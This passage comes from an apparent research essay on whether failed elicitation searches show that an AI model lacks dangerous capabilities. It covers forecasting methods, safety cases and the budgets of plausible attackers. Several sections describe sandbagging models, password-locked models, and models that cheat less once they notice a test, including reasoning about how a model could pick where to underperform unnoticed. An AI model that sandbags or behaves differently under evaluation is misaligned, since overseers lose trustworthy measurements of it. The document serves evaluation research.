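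Suppose five prompts score 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%. The expected best is 34% for one prompt, 41% for two and 51% for five. The curve flattens as it approaches 60%, even if an untested sixth prompt would have scored 90%. Dodge and colleagues therefore make no claim about searches larger than the one that produced the scores. Even within that range, the formula can underestimate the best score because it allows the same prompt to be drawn more than once. Here it gives 51% for five prompts, although the best of the five scored 60%. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the estimate is biased and derives an unbiased version.

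Even when the curve for a small search is accurate, the method that scores best on it may not be the best in a larger search. When Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, the simpler one had the higher expected score in searches of fewer than 10 trials, but a neural network overtook it in larger ones. Similarly, on Gemma-4-31B, GEPA was well behind BudgetAPO at 250 rollouts but level with it at 1,000.

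### What fuzz testers do when nothing crashes

Software testers have a very similar problem. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. If the program hasn't crashed after a day, the tester has to judge how likely an attacker with another fuzzer would be to crash it.

*STADS* (2018) borrows a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. It treats each path through the program as a species, and counts the paths that only one input has reached. The Good–Turing estimate is

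chance that the next input reaches a new path ≈ paths seen exactly once / inputs tried.

When a search finds many things only once, many others probably remain undiscovered. In one fuzzing example, the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new program path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24 hours. This is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability, since most new paths are harmless. The risk still adds up over a long campaign, because at 0.8 in a million, another million inputs would reach about one new path.

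*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources are similar to or smaller than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The same condition applies to any conclusion drawn from a failed prompt search.

An evaluator could apply the estimate to an agent's failed runs after grouping them by approach. If 6 of 200 runs each used an approach that no other run used, the chance that the next run tries something new is about 3%. This would show whether the search was still producing new approaches, but not whether they would work. The result would also depend on how finely the evaluator divided the approaches.

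Many modern fuzzers, called greybox fuzzers, keep the inputs that reached new code and make small changes to them, much as GEPA keeps and revises promising prompts. The inputs are therefore not independent samples, so an early estimate can be badly wrong. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in greybox fuzzing.

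### How flat is a flat curve?

Instead of forecasting, an evaluator can check whether the budget curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues, who gave models much larger token limits than usual, measured the slope at the highest limit they tested (the cap):

slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2),

where y is the score at a given number of tokens. The division converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase. If the score rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold. Below 1 point per tenfold, they describe the remaining growth as weak.

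That threshold corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling, which is very fine for the number of runs. On AISI's 71 CTFs, with five runs each, one extra success adds 0.28 points, so a second success during the last doubling is enough to change a model's classification from levelled off to still improving. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, a single success in one feedback condition adds 1.7 points, so a curve counts as flat only if no run succeeded during the last doubling.

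The rules of a test can also produce a plateau. In the FrontierMath runs without feedback, 94% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Only 6% ran out of tokens, so a higher token cap could have affected very few runs. Scores may also barely rise with one kind of budget but rise steeply with another, as on HealthBench, where more runs helped far more than longer ones.

Models' performance can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

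### Two hours or fourteen?

Token caps have a particularly large effect on time horizons. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's usual definition. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The larger cap also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

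The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a human expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for its trend estimates to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the capped estimates understate what these models can do.

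A cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens in the cheapest successful run rises with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI's round figures for tasks of a minute and an hour would imply a steeper rise.)

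Evaluators can use this relationship to identify failures that may only reflect the token limit. If successful runs on four-hour tasks usually need several million tokens, a failure on a 20-hour task capped at the same number is weak evidence of inability. But the relationship varies a lot from task to task, and newer models may need fewer tokens. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs, but still lists this as an open question.

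*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In every release period, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. The analysis, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses published results from four benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and questions about long documents. It groups the results by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best in each group.

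This contradicts AISI's results less than it might seem to. The four benchmarks consist of questions with a final answer, and a model can't test its answer the way a hacker tests an exploit. The data also compare different models that used different numbers of tokens, so they don't show what one model would do with more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, where Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues raised scores by about 12 points by extending the runs and letting models submit again.

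Ruiloba Portilla excludes repeated sampling and warns that the data are sparse. Scores also generally peaked at higher token counts over time, so even if the plateaus are real, a token limit that was enough for last year's model may not be enough for the next one.

### When the search learns

All these forecasting methods assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues require a fixed chance of success on each task and explicitly exclude self-reflection and jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues assume that the small and large samples of prompts come from the same source. Dodge and colleagues' formula assumes random search.

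A prompt optimizer violates these assumptions by design. The standard estimate of pass@k treats attempts as interchangeable, so Wei and colleagues could no longer use it when they let their agent revise its prompt after each failure. They had to run the whole sequence of attempts and count how many tasks the agent solved.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose a prompt works 0.1% of the time and has failed 30 times. Another 30 attempts with that prompt have a 3% chance of at least one success. If the optimizer learns enough from the failures to write a prompt that works 5% of the time, the chance rises to 79%. An evaluator could not have predicted this increase from the failures, because they would have looked the same whether or not the optimizer could find a better prompt.

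When the success rate is zero, evaluators can sometimes extrapolate from the partial progress shown in transcripts. An agent that fails at step 28 of a 32-step attack is probably closer to success than one that fails at step 2, although the last step may be much harder than the others.

Learning can also make a forecast too high, because an optimizer that keeps revising one prompt may get stuck on a bad idea, while random sampling would have kept trying others. Progress may also come in jumps. On GPT-OSS-20B, most of GEPA's improvement came between 300 and 350 rollouts, so a curve fitted to the first 300 would have predicted almost none of it.

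New strategies are the hardest to predict. Palisade's own agent did badly in its second hacking competition largely because it couldn't connect to other machines. Thousands more runs would have failed in the same way on the challenges that needed a connection, and every method above would have predicted more of those failures. The remedy was a change to the software, which none of the runs sampled.

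Jones and colleagues see forecasting and optimization as complementary. An optimizer may find a prompt so unusual that nobody would come across it in practice, or it may miss a simple one because it is searching the wrong kind of prompt. For capability tests, I'd give less weight to the first problem, since an attacker can run an optimizer too.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

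The scores from a search can also be too high. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt has the same true success rate of 30%. Each measured score then has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average, and the evaluator would report a gain of about 12 points even though no prompt was better than the others.

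The table gives the expected best score for other sizes of search, when the true rate is always 30%.

| Tasks per prompt | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 prompts | Best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 42% | 46% |
| 200 | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| 500 | 32% | 34% | 35% |

In practice the inflation is often smaller. Evaluators usually run all the prompts on the same tasks, and if the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, the scores vary less from prompt to prompt than this calculation assumes.

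Each row of the table also looks like a budget curve, with the score climbing as the search tries more prompts. An evaluator could easily extend the line and conclude that a bigger search would find still more capability. Real searches can look the same. When Wei and colleagues had a model redesign its own scaffold, they plotted the best average score among the versions tried so far, which can never fall. The scores of individual versions varied a great deal, because the practice score was a noisy guide to which changes had helped.

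A false gain makes the search look effective even though it did nothing. This matters even to an evaluator who wants an upper bound and might not mind a score that is too high, because they could wrongly cite the search as strong elicitation when arguing that the model stayed below a threshold.

### A bigger search with a worse result

An optimizer can also find prompts that really improve its practice score but work less well elsewhere. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) tested GEPA with four budgets. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B, had to decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in a review of research on predicting software defects. GEPA had 59 papers to learn from and 59 for validation, and Susnjak kept 1,076 for the final test.

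The table shows average held-out results over five repetitions. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the model included, precision is the share of included papers that were relevant, and F1 combines the two.

| GEPA's budget (full evaluations) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.762 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 0.907 | 0.792 | 0.842 |
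| 12 | 0.905 | 0.799 | 0.848 |
| 24 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.829 |

The largest budget gave the worst F1, below the starting prompt's. Susnjak suggests that GEPA had begun to overfit to the 59 validation papers. The standard error of a prompt's accuracy on so few papers is about 5 points, but the best budget improved held-out accuracy by less than 1 point, so the differences GEPA needed to detect were much smaller than the noise.

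The drop is uncertain. F1 fell by an average of 0.011 from the starting prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.020 across the five repetitions. Susnjak cautions that this doesn't prove that larger budgets always overfit, and the experiment covers only one task and one small, old model. Still, the result gives evaluators a reason to keep the best prompts from smaller budgets, since the last prompt from the biggest search may not be the strongest.

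### Borrowed knowledge and fooled graders

A prompt can raise a score by supplying knowledge that the model under test lacks. In Susnjak's experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote the prompts for the much smaller Qwen model. If a strong model wrote the prompts for a hacking evaluation, it might put most of an exploit into them, and the score would then measure what the two models could do together.

Wei and colleagues avoided this by allowing no outside help, because external knowledge "muddies the water" about what the tested model contributed. Whether to do the same depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. An attacker can use a second model, so the combined score is relevant to the total risk. But if the stronger model can do the task alone, a high combined score is weak evidence of how much danger releasing the weaker one would add.

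Evaluators can check with fairly little effort whether a winning prompt supplies knowledge the tested model lacks. They can repeat the search with the tested model writing its own prompts, or delete the specialist facts from the winning prompt and see how much of the gain remains. They can also give the prompt to an older, weaker model. If that model now succeeds too, the prompt probably supplies much of what the task requires.

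Optimizers also exploit weaknesses in the scoring rule. Susnjak points out that an optimizer finds the prompt that maximises the stated metric, which may not be a good prompt in general. His metric gave 0.4 points for wrongly including a paper and none for wrongly leaving one out. With the smallest budget, GEPA produced prompts that included more papers, both relevant and irrelevant. That was a reasonable response to the metric, because missing a relevant paper is the worse mistake in a literature review.

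The effect could be harder to spot in a dangerous-capability evaluation. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful if it contained a certain keyword. This shortcut is workable for a random sample of requests, but an optimizer rewarded for the keyword might find prompts that make the model mention it without giving any usable instructions.

Even a rare weakness in the grader matters when a search selects for it. Suppose one prompt in a hundred leads the model to write answers that fool the grader half the time. This raises the average score across a random sample of prompts by only half a percentage point, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will tend to pick such a prompt.

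### What held-out tasks can fix

The standard remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out tasks, meaning tasks not used in the search. In the example with 20 equally good prompts, the winner would score about 30% on these tasks, and the false 12-point gain would disappear.

If new tasks are scarce, an evaluator can still remove the effect of luck by running the winning prompt again on the same tasks and reporting only the new runs. This doesn't correct for hints specific to those tasks, but the resulting score is the more relevant one if the attacker has a single target.

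Tasks are no longer held out once they influence the search. If an evaluator checks the held-out score, changes the optimizer and checks again, those tasks influence which version is chosen. After 20 such rounds, the best held-out score can be as inflated as the best practice score.

Held-out tasks don't protect against a weak grader that accepts the same trick on every task. Someone has to read the successful transcripts or check them with a grader that wasn't used during optimization. Knowledge in the prompt can also carry over to the held-out tasks if they need the same specialist facts as the practice tasks.

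The most serious limit is the small number of realistic tasks. AISI had six hacking tasks of eight hours or more and two simulated networks. Suppose an evaluator used three of the six long tasks for the search and kept three for the final score. If the model tried each of those three once and failed, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. More attempts at the same three would narrow the estimate for those tasks, but would provide little evidence of how the model would do on others.

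## When does a failed search show that a model cannot do something?

A low score after a long search is only a test result. To release the model on the basis of that result, a developer needs an inability argument, a structured case that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches this as an argument that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Developers can make the argument inside a safety case, a document long used in nuclear power and aviation to set out the evidence for accepting a system's risks.

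### The argument, claim by claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides an inability argument for hacking that developers can fill in. The argument starts from a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer picks proxy tasks such as capture-the-flag challenges, measures how people at different skill levels do on them, and checks that the model doesn't lift the non-expert to the level of a security apprentice. Developers should begin with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that is no help with those is unlikely to be much help with harder ones.

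A low score on the proxy tasks then supports the conclusion only if four other claims are true.

The proxy task must be no harder than the real one, because a model that fails a harder test might still manage the attack. Goemans and colleagues would use human baselines and expert opinion to show that the proxy meets this condition, and they warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails each test of a separate skill might still pick up what it lacks from material it reads during a real attack.

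A failed search shows that a model cannot do something only if the search was at least as strong as any that a plausible adversary would make. Limited elicitation may be enough when the scenario involves an unskilled attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning as well as prompts, and to keep revising them until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little improvement. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for better techniques, although attackers have good reason to keep their own techniques secret. A government might also have a private collection of software flaws to train on that no evaluator could match.

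The model must have been trying. Goemans and colleagues separate sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, where the evaluators didn't work hard enough.

Finally, conditions must not change before the next test, because a new scaffold or training method can make the earlier search too weak. The template therefore includes a written procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline in an emergency.

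Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of the proxy, of the model's effort and of stable conditions, but only 80% sure that the search was strong enough. If the claims are independent, all four hold with a probability of 58%. A much larger search that raised the 80% to 99% would bring the total to 72%, and no search could bring it above 73%. (If a claim fails, the model may still be harmless, but the test no longer shows it.)

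### Bounding the attacker and bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why the search budget helps with some of these claims and not others. It distinguishes two jobs that evaluators often do with the same techniques. In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, evaluators try to bound what the model itself might do after deployment if something in its surroundings triggers behaviour that the test never showed.

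Whether a red team's failed search bounds what human attackers could do depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with theirs. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. The team also reads the same published research as the terrorists, so it should keep up with them as methods improve. The same comparison applies to prompt optimizers. If an evaluator's search fails after 4,000 rollouts with a good optimizer, that is evidence that an attacker who can run only 400 would also fail, provided that the attacker has no better method.

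An upper bound on the model's own capability is harder to establish, because the model may perform badly for reasons that trying more prompts doesn't address. Redwood Research lists three: sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating what a human would write instead of working out the best approach. Helpful-only training should remove an aversion to harm, because the aversion would also appear during that training, where the developer could correct it. But sandbagging could be much more selective, and if a model holds back only on a few strategically important tests, the behaviour may never appear during ordinary helpful-only training.

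A larger prompt search does little about sandbagging. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous and will try its best on the test, and a 1% chance it is dangerous and will sandbag whatever the prompt. The table gives the probabilities after a failed search.

| | Before the search | After a search that catches 99% of dangerous models that try | After a search that catches 99.9% |
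|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 89% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Dangerous and trying | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous and sandbagging | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first search is well worth running because it cuts the total risk from 11% to 1.2%. The larger one reduces it only to 1.1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from sandbagging. In practice, a prompt search might find wording that the model treats as real use, so it may have some effect on the last row, but the evaluator couldn't know how likely that was.

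Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when a safety case covers only misuse. That is reasonable if the model would also hold back when a criminal uses it. If it holds back only when it recognises a test, the criminal gets its full ability without any prompt search, and comparing the evaluator's search budget with the criminal's no longer gives any assurance of safety.

### Models with a hidden skill

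Researchers can't check an elicitation method against a naturally sandbagging model, because they don't know how well the model could have done. They instead build models with a skill they know is there, such as password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. They use the password to measure the model's true ability, then test whether evaluators without the password can recover the same score.

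*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked skill, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge answers, also worked often but less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. It also introduced a tougher kind of locked model, made with circuit-breaking. This technique changes both the model's internal representations and its output when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

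On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the true ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it. The coding result is more worrying for dangerous-capability tests, because breaking into a network is much more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question.

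Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, put evaluators in a more realistic position, where they didn't know which models were hiding capabilities. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless they received a password. The other three didn't sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the evaluators. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and then 80 more with fine-tuning allowed. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

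| Model | What it did | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without fine-tuning, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly, and named Cedar as the only one fit for release. The team's stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because winning the game required giving at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model. The team based most of these judgments on prompting. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for suspicious jumps in the score. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. Cedar improved less than Yew, a small public model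 padded to look bigger.

The passwords help to explain why. Cedar's was a meaningless string of reserved tokens, which an optimizer that writes sensible English instructions would be very unlikely to produce. Oak's was two-space indentation in the description of its tools, and Oak underperformed when the description used the usual four spaces. An evaluator could have spent a large budget on the wording of Oak's instructions without changing the indentation, because the scaffold sets it.

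To fine-tune a model for each test, the blue team trained it repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, then kept the version that scored highest. This exposed Cedar, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues found after the game that it would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 points.

Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training did more than unlock a hidden skill. Training also raised the score of Baobab, which was not sandbagging, by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. A jump after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who needs an upper bound can use the higher score without settling that question.

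The demonstration had to come from the same test. Training on other tasks helped against Cedar's broad sandbagging but could fail against a model that sandbagged selectively. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either sandbagger.

Fine-tuning may work less well than these results suggest. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own, and they tested only tasks with clear right answers. Their demonstrations also came from a stronger model. Evaluators of a frontier model may not have a stronger model to use, and would need experts to write a correct solution to a dangerous task. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models can resist training-based elicitation too.

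Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is no substitute for testing it. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama 3.3 70B gave falsely incriminating answers to three of them, and Llama 3.1 8B to six.

### Do models notice the test?

To sandbag only on tests, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. On one of the questions used in the study,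 Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at least 95% of the transcripts from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, as tests.

Li and colleagues also had to search for prompts. They tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on each model, because a fixed set understated some models' scores by as much as 0.08. They treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice without a hint. Nobody has tested whether the models answered honestly, so this bound, too, rests on the claim that the model was trying.

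A model may recognise a test when asked but not act differently because of it. The evidence about behaviour is mixed, and most of it concerns honesty and rule-breaking, not skill. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

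The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that Claude models tend to cheat on and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

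None of this is sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. It also reports that the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which is weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A model's awareness that it is being tested can also spoil an evaluation without any proof of bad faith. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

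Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses looks normal. When Redwood wrote, it thought models were barely able to reason deceptively in this way. Two years ago, Goemans and colleagues also thought sandbagging was very unlikely in the models of the time. The results from EvalDetectBench make it much harder to argue today that a model can't work out how to sandbag. Cedar also makes normal-looking scores weaker evidence, because it copied a real weaker model and left nothing suspicious in its transcripts. However, people built Cedar to sandbag. A model that began sandbagging without such help would have to choose carefully where to underperform. Underperforming everywhere would invite engineers to train the weakness away, and underperforming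 on a few tests could leave an odd gap in its results.

### Can a test set an upper bound at all?

Barnett and Thiergart object to upper bounds on capability because nobody can tell when elicitation is complete, a problem that remains even if the model isn't sandbagging. They don't think fine-tuning solves it, because developers can't write demonstrations of skills that humans lack. A model that could find an entirely new type of software flaw might never show that ability when trained on known types.

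Defenders of inability arguments mostly accept this and say that decisions don't need a bound that strong. A developer deciding whether to release a model could use a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that anyone in a named class of attackers, with a stated budget, will get the model past the threshold before the next test in six months." Redwood Research similarly defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit for particular models in a particular setting. It thinks the success of elicitation is a messy empirical question and that companies can reasonably use simplifying assumptions if they state them clearly.

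On misuse, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for evaluators who search better than the attackers, but doubt that evaluators do so now. Evaluators could gain that advantage from, for example, a helpful-only model or the ability to fine-tune, but they would lose it if somebody stole the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also expect that beating amateurs will be easier for evaluators than beating governments. The dispute is therefore largely about how much an adversary could spend, and evidence can help settle it.

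The 5% figure also needs evidence, which a developer could gather by recording its past bounds and counting how many an outsider later broke. If ten bounds in a row held, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 5% or less would take 59 in a row, and a new model might behave differently from the ones in the record. For now, such percentages are expert judgment, but they are more useful than an unqualified statement that the model "cannot" do something, because others can dispute them and check them later.

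The sceptics have the stronger argument when a model is acting by itself, because there is no outside attacker whose budget the evaluators can exceed. Knowing the date and budget of the search therefore doesn't help much.

### When fine-tuning has to join the search

Prompting a helpful-only model can be enough when attackers can reach the model only through the developer's servers and can't fine-tune it, and the developer has separate grounds for thinking that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research similarly says that developers who can show that a model is incapable of targeted sandbagging probably don't need to fine-tune it for each dangerous task.

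If attackers can fine-tune the model, evaluators have to fine-tune it too. Otherwise their search is weaker than the attackers', and its failure doesn't show that the attackers' would fail. Attackers can always fine-tune open-weight models, and they can fine-tune closed ones if the developer sells fine-tuning without effective checks or can't protect the weights from them. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it did malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss before release.

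Evaluators should also fine-tune when they can't rule out sandbagging, even if no attacker could fine-tune the model. In the earlier example, a fine-tuning step that exposed nine in ten sandbagging models would cut the figure in the last row of the table from 1.1% to about 0.1%, which no amount of extra prompting could do. The case for fine-tuning is strongest on long agentic tasks, given the coding result in *The Elicitation Game*, and when a good score would change the release decision.

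The training tasks have to closely resemble the test tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task lands in the test half, the model is never trained on the task it sandbags. Oak is a real case of the same problem. But training on nearly identical tasks may teach the model something new, so the evaluator may overstate what the model could do before training. For a release decision, overstating is usually the safer error.

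Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a model's full ability even when the model isn't resisting, because human demonstrations may teach it methods that don't suit it. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one using its own methods. A model may also recognize that a human wrote the demonstrations, and sandbag only on text it writes itself. One proposed remedy is to insert human corrections into the model's answers at irregular points, so that it can't predict whether human text or its own comes next.

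Evaluators of open-weight models face a further problem, because nobody can recall the copies if a later test goes badly. A developer can retest a closed model when better methods appear and withdraw it if necessary. A failed search before an open-weight release, even one that includes fine-tuning, covers only the methods available at the time. Once the weights are public, the relevant adversary includes everyone who will ever improve a fine-tuning method, and Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine-learning community.

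## What could an adversary plausibly spend?

A failed search is evidence about attackers only if the evaluator searched at least as hard as they would, so evaluators need to estimate attackers' resources. One published scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of who could steal a frontier model. It sorts attackers into five levels by the size of the operation they can mount. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research secrets.

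| Level | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget for one operation | Starting position | Long hacking runs the whole budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited professional experience, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | 100 |
| 2 | Individual professional hacker | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | 1,000 |
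| 3 | Major criminal group, well-resourced terrorist organisation, or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (insiders have less money but real access) | 100,000 |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 specialists from several fields, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | 1 million |
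| 5 | Top-priority operation of the most capable states | 1,000 experts years ahead of published work, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | 100 million |

We calculated the last column, which is not from RAND, by dividing each budget by $10, the average AISI paid for a hacking run of up to 50 million tokens. The results are upper limits because no real operation would spend its whole budget on AI.

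At that price, a GEPA search of average length costs $39,360, which is far beyond the budgets at levels 1 and 2 but only about 4% of the budget at level 3. A level 2 attacker could afford a search of 250 rollouts, which costs $2,500. Anyone could pay the few dollars it costs to have a coding agent read the logs of failed runs. The largest practical difference is therefore between levels 2 and 3, where the budget grows a hundredfold.

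RAND treats the levels as points on a continuum and wrote them for hacking operations. The levels fit biological weapons less well because money and computer skills don't supply a laboratory or people who know how to work in one.

### What groups have spent

The budgets in the table are for one operation, and organised groups can have much more money. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) studied the leaked internal chats of Conti, a ransomware group that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. They traced $77.9 million in Bitcoin ransom payments to Conti and $26.5 million to its predecessor, Ryuk. They also found $31.2 million in expenses, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. The chats cover about 20 months, so Conti spent around $1.6 million a month.

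The core group shared each ransom payment with affiliates, the contractors who broke into the victims' networks, and in the most common arrangement it kept only 20%. But the traced payments are probably incomplete. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, put Conti's proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone.

Conti's labour was cheap. One manager listed a team of 81 people, including 16 reverse engineers and 6 researchers, with a monthly payroll of $146,294, or about $1,800 each. Ten people on that wage would cost about $108,000 for six months, leaving a level 3 operation nearly $900,000 for everything else, including AI.

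A criminal business also has to make a profit, and this limits run budgets much more than search budgets. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, 28% of victims paid, and the median payment was $59,565. If every paying victim paid the median, an attack would bring in about $16,700 on average, and an attacker who spent more than that on runs against each victim would lose money. But an attacker planning a hundred attacks would expect about $1.7 million, so it could be worth spending a six-figure sum on a prompt or scaffold that improved all of them. The most ambitious groups can afford more than these figures suggest, because a few ransoms are far above the median. The largest likely payment that Gray and colleagues found was $9.5 million.

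The Record cites an estimate that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. At the 2026 price, an attacker could buy access to a hundred networks for about $44,000, and so get a hundred first attempts at targets that lock intruders out. Much of this access is cheap partly because it is of limited use.

States have far larger budgets and don't need to make a profit. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that the director of the FBI implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. At the full $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, which the US budget could have covered.

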